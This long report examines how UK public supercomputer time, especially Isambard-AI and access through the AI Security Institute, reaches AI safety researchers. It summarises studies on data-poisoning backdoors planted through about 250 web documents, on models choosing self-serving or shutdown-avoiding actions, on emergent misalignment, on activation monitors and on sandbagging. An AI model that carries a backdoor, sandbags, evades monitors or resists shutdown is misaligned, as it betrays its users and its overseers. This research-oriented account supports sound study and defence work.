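Safety features more prominently in the government's offers to companies. Sovereign AI lists "trust & assurance" among the subjects for start-ups that want computing time. It also runs a scheme to buy new AI products for the public sector, whose first four challenges include one on managing the risks of AI agents. A university group cannot apply for either unless it forms a company. Some safety researchers get time on Isambard-AI through AISI, outside all of these calls.

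### Which projects fit which awards

A safety group would need 80,000 GPU hours to pretrain four models like Tice and colleagues', which is eight times a Gateway award. With the 50% top-up, a Gateway award would still not be enough to pretrain even one of the models.

The group could not properly get round this by splitting the experiment across several Gateway applications. UKRI doesn't limit how many applications a researcher can submit, but each project has to stand on its own, which a quarter of an experiment would not. Returning users also have lower priority in the lottery. Rapid Access would cover one model, but the group would have to be a small company to qualify.

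An Innovator award would have been enough. At the maximum of 150,000 GPU hours, it would have left the group 70,000 for early tests, failed runs and a few repeats. Training each version three times would have taken 240,000 GPU hours, which is more than an Innovator award allows but only about a sixth of the largest award in the open access call and 3% of that call's total budget.

Those calls have closed, and the UK government's official AIRR page lists only Gateway and Rapid Access. More large calls seem likely, because the government described AI for Science as the first of a series. BriCS's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* also describes AI open access as a route with fixed deadlines, which may mean UKRI intends to repeat it. But a group that is already prepared to start its experiment has no published date for the next large call.

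Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further, takes far less computing power. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the same rule of thumb as before. At the average speed of Tice and colleagues' training, that is less than four GPU hours. A group could make 100 versions of the model, each with different data or settings, in about 365 GPU hours. Small jobs often run less efficiently, but even at a tenth of the speed, all 100 would use little more than a third of a Gateway award.

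Interpretability work can also use little GPU time. To study what happens inside the same model, a group might run it on a billion tokens of text and record its internal activity. This would take about 12 GPU hours at the same speed, or 120 for a model ten times larger. Analysing the records would take more, and some methods involve training extra networks on them. Still, 10,000 GPU hours are ample, and a small group may well run out of staff time or reach the three-month limit before using them all.

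A group that has to pretrain its models could also make them smaller. Four equal runs within a Gateway award would have 2,500 GPU hours each, an eighth of what Tice and colleagues used. With the same ratio of text to parameters, each model could have about 2.4 billion parameters instead of 6.9 billion, and train on about 195 billion tokens. This would still be a pretraining experiment, but it would leave no GPU hours for failed runs or repeats. The group would also need evidence that its findings applied to larger models, which it could not produce with a Gateway award.

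## The AI Security Institute's use of the machine and the access it grants to others

AISI can use Isambard-AI without applying through UKRI's calls, and it can give outside researchers time on the machine. At least one non-profit has trained very large models this way. AISI's public pages do not include the size of its share or how it chooses whom to help.

### What AISI is entitled to

According to AISI's *About*, the institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute in the AIRR and the UK's "exascale supercomputing programme". The exascale programme is a separate plan for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. Isambard-AI's £225 million budget is 15% of the £1.5 billion, which is the cost of the machines, not money that AISI can spend. AISI's own funding is £66 million a year.

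AISI does not break down the £1.5 billion figure, which is hard to match to the government's plans. In its roadmap for public computing, the UK government promised up to £2 billion over several years, including more than £1 billion for the AIRR and up to £750 million for Edinburgh. AISI's figure probably includes machines that nobody can use yet. It may also be out of date, because the same page still describes AISI as part of DSIT, which has been abolished.

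Neither AISI's page nor UKRI's 2023 announcement, *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*, defines "priority". The term might mean that AISI has a fixed share of the machine, or that its jobs start sooner than other users'. The power to pause large awards would be one way to make room for AISI.

Williams and Alam's planning slides from April 2024, *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity*, suggest that AISI would have its own allocation. Their diagram of the bodies that would allocate time on the machine lists AISI separately from the UKRI and government schemes, next to the University of Bristol and the National Composites Centre. Those two bodies' shares are public, but AISI's is not.

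Even a 5% share, the same as the University of Bristol's, would give AISI up to 2.4 million GPU hours a year, more than UKRI had for the whole Innovator call.

AISI's priority may also be less secure than it sounds. Williams and Alam noted that UKRI would manage access and have "discretion as to use and prioritisation". The grant terms in BriCS's *Isambard AI Project Description* mention the Taskforce only as an example of the public bodies the machine should serve. AISI and the AIRR now answer to different departments, which have to agree on that priority.

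### What AISI has used it for

The team that became AISI expected the new computing power from Isambard-AI to "fundamentally change the kind of projects" its researchers could take on, according to a summary of its early progress by the trade association techUK (2024).

AISI ran three of the first twenty or so projects on Phase 1. That is a large number for one organisation, but projects vary so much in size that it is a poor guide to how much computing time AISI used. Phase 1 is also only about 3% of the machine.

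Most of AISI's published work since then probably needed little time on Isambard-AI. Posts on AISI's *Blog* are mainly about tests of finished models, for example of how well they carry out cyberattacks or whether they cheat. When AISI tests a company's private model, the company normally runs the model on its own computers. AISI also seems to use a commercial cloud for at least part of its research platform, since in July 2026 it described using AI to search that platform for "cloud misconfigurations".

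Isambard-AI would be more useful for experiments that involve training and for work on open-weight models, which AISI has to run itself or pay someone else to run. In October 2026, for example, AISI published research on whether removing dangerous material from the pretraining data of open-weight protein models makes them safer. In its summary of the research, AISI does not say which computers it used.

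### How outsiders get time through AISI

The best-documented case of AISI sharing its access is a paper from Geodesic Research, an AI safety non-profit. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested a way to stop models from learning bad behaviour along with useful skills. They write that the work was "made possible only by" AISI's support in granting access to Isambard-AI.

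Their largest model had 550 billion parameters. Loading it takes at least 12 of the machine's GPUs, and training it takes several times more. Few non-profits own that much hardware. UKRI had also run calls for large awards, so "only" may mean that the group had no other compute available, rather than no other way to apply.

Williams and Alam describe a simple way for AISI to share its time on Isambard-AI. The leader of a project can invite other people to use the project's hours, so AISI could invite outside researchers to join one of its own projects or have a separate project set up for them.

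The Challenge Fund offers universities and non-profits in any country £50,000 to £200,000 per project. In *Grants*, AISI tells applicants to the fund that it "may be able to provide funding or compute" to support a collaboration, "on a case-by-case basis". This is the closest thing to a published procedure for getting compute from the institute. AISI does not mention Isambard-AI there, or explain how much compute a project could get or what would count in its favour.

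Existing contacts may therefore matter. The Geodesic paper has seven authors, one of whom works at AISI, and O'Brien had already written a paper with Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist. Cameron Tice and Puria Radmard, who are listed first on *Alignment Pretraining*, also worked on the Geodesic paper, so the group had experience of training models on Isambard-AI. None of this shows that AISI favours people it knows. It might have chosen the same group in an open competition, and researchers who work together often publish together. But a university group without such contacts has no published way to ask for the same help, except perhaps by applying for a grant.

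AISI announces its cash grants on its blog, with posts about the opening of its Systemic Safety Grants, the 20 projects that won them and the 60 winners of a later programme. No post title up to October 2026 announces an award of computing time to outside researchers.

### The Alignment Project and its compute

That later programme, the Alignment Project, has published rules, but the compute it offers appears to come from commercial providers. AISI launched it in July 2025 with a coalition of governments, companies and charities, and with more than £15 million in initial funding. The year before, Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

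By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60, so fewer than one in 13 succeeded. The average grant was about £450,000.

Universities, other research bodies, non-profits and companies in any country could apply for between £50,000 and £1 million, and the funders would consider larger requests. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) required the lead applicant to have an employment contract that lasted as long as the grant, which ruled out most PhD students as leaders, although they could join a team. Independent researchers could also apply, and AISI would usually find an organisation to manage the grant for them. Instead of a grant, companies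 might receive investment in exchange for shares.

The grants cover salaries, which UKRI's awards of computing time do not. The ELLIS Institute in Germany, for example, will use its grant to support five researchers for two years while they study whether models can detect when they are being tested.

AISI staff judged the first round of applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability to do the work. Each applicant who reached the second round worked with an AISI researcher, called a research sponsor, to improve the proposal. The sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the final versions, and a separate board made the decisions.

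AISI told applicants that it had a substantial compute budget "with AWS and other providers". The UK government said that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, would contribute up to £5 million in credits. AISI's *The Alignment Project* also offers API credits, which pay for sending questions to AI companies' models. Applicants could request dedicated hardware if they needed it for safety or security. The "other providers" could include Isambard-AI, but AISI does not name it in any of these offers.

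If AISI divided the £5 million equally among 60 projects, each would get about £83,000 of credits. That would buy about 62,000 GPU hours, enough to train three of Tice and colleagues' models, at the $1.75 per GPU hour they assume and an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound. At twice the hourly price, it would buy enough to train only one. Either number of GPU hours is several times larger than a Gateway award.

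An equal split is unlikely, though, because many of the projects need little compute. Economists at Yale and MIT are working on rules and incentives for AI systems. At Stanford, Ben Van Roy is developing a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Another Stanford team, which is testing a new training method on larger models, would have more use for the credits.

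The three projects that AISI describes in its announcement are all led from North America. UK universities did receive money from AISI's earlier Systemic Safety Grants, which paid for research on making society more resilient to AI risks. AISI lists projects at Ulster University, Imperial College London, Glasgow, Edinburgh and Oxford, among others. The Imperial project is about keeping data confidential while a model runs, and the project at Glasgow and Edinburgh is about the risks of AI in wearable devices.

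The Alignment Project is now closed. In February 2026 AISI planned to open another round that summer, but it has since said it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It expects to offer other academic grants.

### Whether AISI should decide who gets time

Much of the case for AISI's role rests on its expertise. It has more than 100 technical staff, including former team leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These staff are better able to judge an alignment experiment than the fusion scientists and medical researchers who might have reviewed it in UKRI's open access call.

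AISI can also support work, such as the Geodesic study, that does not fit easily into UKRI's priority areas. AISI's own research areas include alignment and control (keeping AI systems in check even if they don't behave as intended).

There is little evidence that AISI is also quicker than UKRI. It planned to take about eight to ten weeks over Challenge Fund applications and about ten weeks from the first deadline to a decision in the Alignment Project, while Gateway takes about a month. AISI could presumably decide faster when a group wants only computing time, but it has published no figures for such requests.

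The main worry about AISI as a gatekeeper is that its priorities are narrower than the field's. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical study of AI governance, describes two shifts in AISI's mandate within 15 months, from broad AI safety towards national security. The institute's original plans included research on bias, privacy and effects on democracy. AISI's *Our priority research areas* states the Alignment Project's goal as stopping AI systems from putting "our collective security" at risk.

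A group that studies discrimination by chatbots might therefore be less likely to get help than one that studies deception. However, AISI still has teams working on how AI influences people and how society can adapt to it, and several of its Systemic Safety Grants went to projects with no obvious link to national security.

AISI's close ties with the AI companies are another concern. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also support it. AISI told applicants that some funders might score proposals by their own methods as well as the common criteria. AISI also relies on the companies' cooperation to test their models before release. University researchers who want to criticise a frontier lab may reasonably prefer to get compute from a body with fewer such ties.

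There is no sign that AISI has refused anyone for this reason, but the public would not necessarily know if it had. The rules on publication are also not fully clear. AISI said it would decide any restrictions on Alignment Project research case by case, and advised researchers to check with their funder before releasing results. Some checks make sense for work that could help an attacker. In the Geodesic case, at least, AISI's support did not stop O'Brien and colleagues from reporting that their method worked no better than a simpler existing one, or from releasing their models and data.

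The lack of information about AISI's share is harder to defend. The government published the budget of the *AI open access call*, so applicants could see what they were competing for. Without a similar figure for AISI, outsiders cannot tell how much of Isambard-AI goes to safety research, or whether AISI leaves part of its allocation unused while university groups wait for the next call.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates AISI's accountability as "adequate", mainly because it publishes its test results and shares its testing software. That is fair for its evaluations, but it doesn't cover computing time. Secrecy about individual security tests is easy to justify, but a yearly total of GPU hours would reveal very little about them. AISI could publish that total with a list of the outside groups it has helped, as it already does for its grants.

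## Safety experiments that used Isambard-AI

AISI does not list the outside groups it has helped, so the best record of safety research on Isambard-AI is the papers that acknowledge using it. Three of them describe large training experiments. Researchers from non-profits, government and companies led all three, though two included people who also had university posts. The clearest example of university-led work is a smaller study from Oxford.

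Researchers tend to acknowledge using a supercomputer in a sentence or two of their papers, and don't always say which experiments ran on it.

### Whether writing about AI changes how a model behaves

Tice and colleagues ran an experiment to test their suspicion that a model learns from its pretraining text how AI systems tend to behave, and then behaves that way itself when told it is an AI assistant. If they are right, companies may be making their models less safe by training them on the usual warnings about AI and stories about treacherous machines.

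The group compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters:

- The baseline learnt from ordinary web text, including whatever it happened to contain about AI.
- The filtered version learnt from the same text without most of the material on AI. The group used a list of blocked terms to find documents about AI or about hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000. It removed 9.3% of the pretraining text this way and filled the gap with repeats of other documents.
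- The "bad examples" version had the ordinary text plus 5 billion tokens about AI systems behaving badly, or about 1% of the total.
- The "good examples" version had the ordinary text plus the same amount about AI systems behaving well in difficult situations.

The group used other language models to write the extra text, about 15 million documents in the form of news stories, research papers, science fiction and film plots. It also added some of these during midtraining, roughly the last tenth of training, which uses longer and better documents.

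Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model has to design its own successor, and it can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the model's own. The bad option always gives the model some advantage, such as more resources or a way to avoid being shut down.

The group used Claude Opus 4.5 to write 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety and 1,503 from textbooks. The extra documents described situations like those in the article questions. The group wrote none to match the textbook questions, so these test whether the effect extends to new situations.

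Before post-training, the models chose the bad option this often:

| Version | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than filtering. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because many of the examples show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, while the filtered data contained almost nothing about such choices. This is convenient for developers because adding documents is easier than finding and removing everything unhelpful that people have written about AI.

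The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, because they raised the figure by only six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones. The evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models worse therefore comes mainly from the filtered version, and the filter removed neutral and favourable writing too.

The group then gave all four models the same post-training, with about 2 million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. The differences shrank but did not disappear. When the group also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline chose the bad option 34% of the time on the article questions, while the model with good examples did so 9% of the time. Oddly, the model with bad examples also did better than the baseline, possibly because post-training can correct bad behaviour more easily if the model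 has already seen plenty of it.

Including good examples throughout training lowered the model's average score on seven standard tests of ability to 45%, from 49% for the baseline. Its score fell from 85% to 74% on an easy science test and from 66% to 55% on a test of everyday physical reasoning, but it followed instructions as well as the baseline.

The timing of the good examples mattered less than the group might have expected. It trained the finished baseline on another billion tokens, half of them from the documents with good examples. On the measure the group used to compare timings, this model chose the bad option 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for the model that had good examples throughout training. The late-trained model's average ability score was 47%.

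By the usual rule of thumb, training a model this size on a billion extra tokens takes about 36 GPU hours, compared with 20,000 for a complete run. A university group with a Gateway award could test dozens of variations. However, someone had to do the complete runs to find out that extra training works nearly as well. Extra training also can't replace the filtered model, because it doesn't remove what a model has already learnt.

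### What limited compute did to the results

Tice and colleagues trained several small models instead of one or two large ones, which let them compare more kinds of text. But models this small can't carry out long tasks or use software tools, so the tests measure which action a model picks from a list. A model that picks the honest option might still act dishonestly in a longer task.

Each version was run only once, so chance could explain the six-point effect of the bad examples or some of the loss in ability. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop from 45% to 9%, and the group cites research suggesting that repeated runs usually give similar results.

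Reusing an older model as the baseline also weakened the comparison slightly, because the four versions did not all come from one set of runs. The models with extra documents saw their text in a different order, which the group thinks may have affected their ability scores.

It is also unclear how much of the work ran on Isambard-AI. The group thanks BriCS for access to the machine, and Lindley Lentati and Cambridge Inference for their support, but does not say how much compute came from each. It also does not mention AISI as a source of compute, although one of the six authors works there.

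The University of Bristol calls the study an AISI project, while Tice and colleagues describe it as the work of Geodesic Research. Three of them belong to Geodesic, including one who also has a post at Cambridge. Another author is at Oxford.

### How many corrupted documents it takes to compromise a model

Companies pretrain their models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could post documents that teach a model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. Researchers call this a backdoor, and it is hard to find because the model behaves normally the rest of the time.

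Earlier studies of data poisoning assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an enormous number of documents, so the attack looked harder as models grew. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

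The researchers pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice as much text. They trained each of these setups with 100, 250 and 500 corrupted documents mixed in, three times each from different random starting points, for 72 models in all. The harmless backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which is easy to measure during pretraining.

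The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The attack therefore doesn't get harder as models and their training data grow. It may get easier, because more web text gives an attacker more places to plant documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two further sets of experiments. In one, they resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open-weight model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned two finished models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The number of corrupted examples still mattered most, even when they increased the clean data for Llama a hundredfold.

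The group did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the kind of post-training that companies use, but further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. More complicated behaviour, such as an agent sabotaging a task only in certain circumstances, might take more documents to teach.

Souly and colleagues trained every model three times, so they can show that their main result was not due to chance in a single run. But training the 72 models would have taken roughly 220,000 GPU hours at the average training speed in Tice and colleagues' study. That is as many GPU hours as 11 of the models in that study used, and more than the largest Innovator award.

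Isambard-AI may not have supplied those hours. In their note on contributions, Souly and colleagues credit the 72-model experiment to Javier Rando, who was at Anthropic and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, with advice from two Anthropic colleagues, but they don't say which computers he used. Anthropic has far more compute than any university, so it may well have provided the computers.

The Pythia models ran on Baskerville, a smaller public supercomputer at the University of Birmingham, and the group fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service. The group thanks Isambard-AI's staff for their help but does not say what it ran on the machine. By elimination, the Llama experiments and some extra tests are the most likely candidates, but this is a guess.

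The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* gives the machine a larger role. It calls the work a "study using Isambard-AI" and then describes the result across model sizes, which came from the 72 models. Most readers would conclude that Isambard-AI trained those models. The university can see what ran on its machine and may know something the paper leaves out. On the published evidence, though, it is safer to say that Isambard-AI contributed to the study than that it made the main result possible.

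### Confining bad behaviour to an invented word

The second Geodesic study deals with emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start to behave badly in general. Tice and colleagues had tried to prevent this with good examples in the pretraining text, but failed.

Developers can't always avoid training on bad behaviour, because the same data may also teach something useful. One existing defence is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that it is supposed to give harmful answers. The model then links harmful answers to that instruction, and behaves better once developers remove it.

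O'Brien and colleagues tried to do the same with an invented word. A new word has no prior meaning for the model, so developers can decide exactly what it should mean and stop the model from ever producing it. Their main experiment used a 120-billion-parameter open-weight model from Nvidia and had four steps:

1. They trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents about a special mode named by the new word. AI systems may misbehave in this mode, according to the documents, but behave normally outside it. To stop the model from forgetting what it knew, they added 300 million tokens of text it had already seen.
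2. They taught it to hold a conversation, using 200,000 examples that did not contain the word.
3. They told it that it was in the special mode and trained it on 18,447 conversations full of dangerous advice about money, medicine and extreme sports. In most versions of this data the advice also had a harmless style, such as German or Shakespearean English.
4. They tested it without the word, to see whether it would keep the style and drop the danger.

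The method partly worked. The model gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same instructions in step 3 but had never seen the documents. On six tests of other bad behaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. The harmless styles mostly carried over.

However, inoculation prompting needs no special documents or midtraining, and it reduced dangerous advice further. It did about as well on the other bad behaviour and was better at preserving some of the styles.

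The group then tested its own method and found several weaknesses. It wrote new documents in which the special mode had nothing to do with harm. In one version, the mode only made the AI talk about baking. These documents also reduced bad behaviour, though by less, so part of the original benefit did not come from what the documents said about safety.

More documents did not reliably help either. The group trained nine models on different amounts, and the rate of dangerous advice was lowest, at 26%, with 300 million tokens. It rose to 38% with six times as many. The method didn't work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family. On the 550-billion-parameter one, it reduced other bad behaviour but had little effect on dangerous advice.

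The most worrying problem for a developer is that a user could set off the bad behaviour by accident, without using the invented word. When the group told the 120-billion-parameter model in plain English that it was in "quarantine mode", the rate of dangerous advice rose from 21% to 51%. "Simulation mode" and "sandbox mode" also raised the rate.

Most of these findings depended on having enough compute to repeat the experiment. If the group had trained only one model, using the size and amount of text that worked best, it might have reported a promising new safety method. Instead, it concluded that the method is not ready for developers to rely on.

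The group also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. Repeated runs with the same setup sometimes produced very different results. Only one set of documents kept the bad behaviour contained in every run, and even inoculation prompting failed in at least one. This is a reason to repeat Tice and colleagues' experiment, though it doesn't show that pretraining is equally unpredictable.

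Isambard-AI's size mattered here because of the memory it provided, a different reason from the pretraining study. Step 1 changed all 120 billion parameters, which typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1.9 terabytes in total. That would fill at least 20 of the machine's GPUs, not counting the memory needed to process text. A university laboratory with eight GPUs could not have trained the model this way, even with unlimited time.

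In addition to public compute, O'Brien and colleagues used free credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate documents and grade answers with those companies' models. One author is from AISI, one works at OpenAI and five are at Geodesic, and none lists a university affiliation.

The experiment was still simpler than real post-training. It tested only single replies, not long tasks, and used 200,000 conversations, whereas Nvidia's own post-training for the 120-billion-parameter model used about 7 million examples of reasoning. The method also assumes that developers know which of their data contains the bad behaviour.

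### Looking for safety work led by universities

No public catalogue lists the papers that used Isambard-AI, but UK researchers usually acknowledge it in a standard form of words. Seven full-text searches for these acknowledgements on arXiv, a website where AI researchers post their papers, found one safety paper clearly led by a UK university.

That is a minimum, and probably well below the true number. Each search returned at most ten papers. The searches covered no other website, and could not find unpublished projects or papers that don't acknowledge Isambard-AI. They also missed the pretraining study and the poisoning study. The pretraining study may have been missed because Tice and colleagues thank the "Isambard Datacenter", but Souly and colleagues use the standard wording, so this doesn't explain why the poisoning study was missed.

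*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) is about activation monitors, programs that check a model's internal calculations for signs of bad behaviour. Developers can also read what a model writes, including its reasoning, but future models may not reason in readable text. Monitors would then matter more, if the internal calculations contain information that the text doesn't.

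To test this, the group asked models to judge stories in which people wonder whether they were in the wrong. Each model judged every story twice, once with a hint from the user about the preferred answer and once without. The monitor had to work out whether the hint had changed the model's answer.

Oldfield and colleagues trained some monitors on the model's original calculations and others on the calculations the same model made when it processed an altered record of the conversation. They altered the record by paraphrasing it, putting the whole conversation into a single message, or adding an instruction at the start. If the original calculations contained useful information that the others lacked, the monitors trained on them should do better.

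Monitors with the original calculations did only slightly better than those with altered records. The score was the chance that a monitor would rate a case where the hint had changed the answer above one where it hadn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Across the four models, monitors scored between 0.96 and 0.98 with the original calculations and between 0.95 and 0.97 with altered records that kept the exact words. The gap between the original and the best alternative was never more than 0.014.

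The advantage was often larger in harder cases, where rewording the story changed whether the hint made a difference. A much simpler method, which uses only the model's confidence in its answer, did well overall but poorly on these cases. The group also found a small advantage in a second task, where a hidden instruction told an AI agent to accept a code change.

The models only had to choose between two short answers, so the results may not apply to an agent that works for hours. The group also doesn't explain where the advantage comes from. Still, the study is useful to anyone who plans to rely on such monitors, because it suggests that much of their success on simple tasks doesn't depend on access to the original calculations.

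A university can do this kind of safety research well with a modest amount of compute. The largest of the four models has 32 billion parameters and fits on a single Isambard-AI GPU. For the main experiment, the group trained 80 monitors, five for each combination of four models and four kinds of record. All the models were open-weight because the group needed access to their internals.

Three of the six authors are at Oxford, two are at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and one is at Toyota Motor Europe, which helped fund the project. Oldfield thanks Isambard-AI for a grant of GPU time but doesn't say how large it was or how he applied for it.

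Other papers in the search results covered topics close to safety. *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026) is about the risks of AI that creates medical images, but the research also used a German computing centre and had mostly German and European funding. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) is close to interpretability research and examines models that process video and text together.

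Most of the results were from other fields. They included *Spectral Diffusion for Protein Dynamics* (2026), on how proteins move, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), on a model pretrained on historical text. The historical model shows that academic groups can get time on Isambard-AI to pretrain models for purposes other than safety.

The pattern is similar at the machine's own conference. The draft programme for the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard Summit 2026* (2026) lists 14 research talks by university speakers in the main sessions, only one of them in the session on AI security. In that talk, Yali Du of King's College London was to discuss how hundreds of AI agents behave when their individual interests conflict with the common good. Her group found that newer models can produce worse results for society than older ones when pursuing individual gain. It isn't clear from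 the summary of her talk what ran on Isambard-AI.

One talk in 14 is not many for a subject that McIntosh-Smith and colleagues described in 2024 as a priority for the AIRR, though a conference programme is only a rough guide because the organisers choose the speakers.

AISI gave the other two talks in that session and two more in a parallel track. According to Jason Gwartz's summary, AISI has used Isambard-AI since the first pilots, for everything from daily coding to large training jobs, and the machine is "a critical part" of its safety research. AISI therefore probably uses the machine more than its blog suggests. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing reports that AISI staff have also built tools to send jobs to Isambard-AI from their own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud.

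One of the AISI talks covered sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. AISI tried ten ways of detecting it in a game between two teams, and none was reliably good enough. The more effective methods needed deep access to the model, which outside testers often don't have. It is unclear from the programme how much of this work ran on Isambard-AI.

### Which studies needed the machine, and who led them

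| Study | Who led it | Authors with a university post | What ran on Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Geodesic Research | 2 of 6 | Part of the work; share not published |
| Souly and colleagues | AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute | 3 of 13 | Not published |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Geodesic Research | None of 7 | Apparently all the training |
| Oldfield and colleagues | University of Oxford | 5 of 6 | Not published |

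The two Geodesic studies are the most likely to have needed Isambard-AI. Before it opened, the largest GPU systems in the UK had only a few hundred older GPUs each, according to McIntosh-Smith and colleagues. On a system with 300 A100s, each about a third as fast as an Isambard-AI GPU, training a single model from the pretraining study would have occupied every GPU for almost nine days. A public service could not easily have given one project that much time for each of several models.

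Pontus Stenetorp's group at University College London trained a large language model from scratch entirely on British computers in 2023, according to the summary of his talk at the summit. The University of Bristol therefore exaggerates when it says that this wasn't possible in the UK before Isambard-AI. Isambard-AI let groups train larger models and more versions of them.

Geodesic could also have rented GPUs. At the price Tice and colleagues assume, pretraining the three models in their main comparison would have cost about $105,000. A charity with generous donors could pay that, but most university groups could not afford it for one experiment. Renting GPUs for the 550-billion-parameter model would have been harder, because it needs many connected GPUs at once.

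The poisoning study would probably have gone ahead without Isambard-AI. Anthropic had the means to train the 72 models, and the group already had time on Baskerville. The Oxford group could have run its monitors on a few rented GPUs, although perhaps with fewer models or repeats. For researchers like these, free time on Isambard-AI saves money and makes the results more reliable, but it doesn't let them do a kind of research they couldn't do before.

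No UK university is known to have led a safety study on Isambard-AI with pretraining on the scale of Geodesic's. The size of the awards does not fully explain this, because universities can get enough time for such work, at least for some subjects. The University of Bristol reports that Stenetorp's group has used more than half a million GPU hours on the machine for its work on British languages. That is enough to train 25 models like Tice and colleagues'. Perhaps few safety groups had a large project ready, or they applied and lost to projects that fitted the calls better.

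Tice and colleagues released their models, training text and test questions, so a university group with a few GPUs can study how the four versions differ internally without pretraining them again. OpenAI has also used Geodesic's documents in its own experiments, according to the University of Bristol.

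## What usage records, surveys and the government's evaluation show

Published papers can't show whether university safety groups were refused large awards or never applied for them. Finding out would require records of who requested computing time, who received it and what they ran. The government and the University of Bristol have released some totals, and in November 2026 the government published an evaluation of the AIRR with two related studies. None of the published figures separates safety research from other work.

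### How many projects and users

Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. But the government's evaluation, carried out by the consultancy London Economics, counted 414 projects at 43 UK universities, Salmon reports. The technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in a written answer that more than 350 projects were running on Isambard-AI in January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

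The three project counts cover different things:

| Count | Whose projects | Machines | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 350 | All users | Isambard-AI | Running in January 2026 |
| 414 | Universities | The AIRR, then Isambard-AI and Dawn | Set-up and first phase of operation |
| About 1,000 | All users | Isambard-AI | First 12 months |

Many projects last only a few months, so the total for a year is much higher than the number running on any one day. If about 350 projects were always running and each lasted just over four months, about 1,000 would finish each year. That duration is a plausible average, since Gateway projects last three months and Innovator projects six. The University of Bristol's total also includes projects from companies and public bodies, and presumably those of its own staff, many of which are small.

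The counts are therefore compatible, but they are a poor measure of how much computing any field gets. The largest open access award is 350 times the 4,000 GPU hours that a new Bristol project receives, yet each counts as one project. If 5% of projects were about safety, they could have used well under 1% of the machine's time or far more than 5%. User numbers have the same problem, because a student who ran one short job may count the same as someone who trained models for months.

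### What users told the evaluators

London Economics evaluated how the government set up the AIRR and its first phase of operation. Salmon doesn't give the exact dates, but the evaluation cites supercomputer rankings from November 2025, so the work continued at least until then. The government calls it a baseline evaluation, which normally describes conditions near the start of a programme so that later studies can measure change against it.

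About two-fifths of users said that access to the AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services. The vast majority said the benefits outweighed the time and resources needed to get access. London Economics also found that staff who run the machines had gained skills, and that the AIRR had made it easier for universities and companies to work together. The firm called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" by the standards of government infrastructure, although Isambard-AI was about ten months late under its grant terms.

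The survey's reliability depends partly on how many people answered, which Salmon doesn't report. With 100 randomly chosen respondents, a result of 40% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, compared with about three for 1,000. A low response rate would be a bigger problem than a small sample, because people whose projects went well may be more willing to respond.

The survey is good evidence about the experience of people who were given access, because they would probably have said so if the application process had been unbearable or the machine had rarely worked. It is weaker evidence about results, because "innovations, products or services" could cover anything from a medical device on sale to a new piece of research code, and users who hope to apply again have a reason to answer favourably. But some projects had barely started, so the share reporting results may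 rise.

The survey also can't show how much of this would have happened anyway. Souly and colleagues could truthfully have said that Isambard-AI contributed to a new finding about data poisoning, even though their study would probably have gone ahead without it. To measure the machine's effect, evaluators need to know what similar researchers achieved without access, and Salmon mentions no such comparison group. A survey of users also can't show what happened to the people UKRI turned down, who may have rented GPUs, shrunk their experiments or given up.

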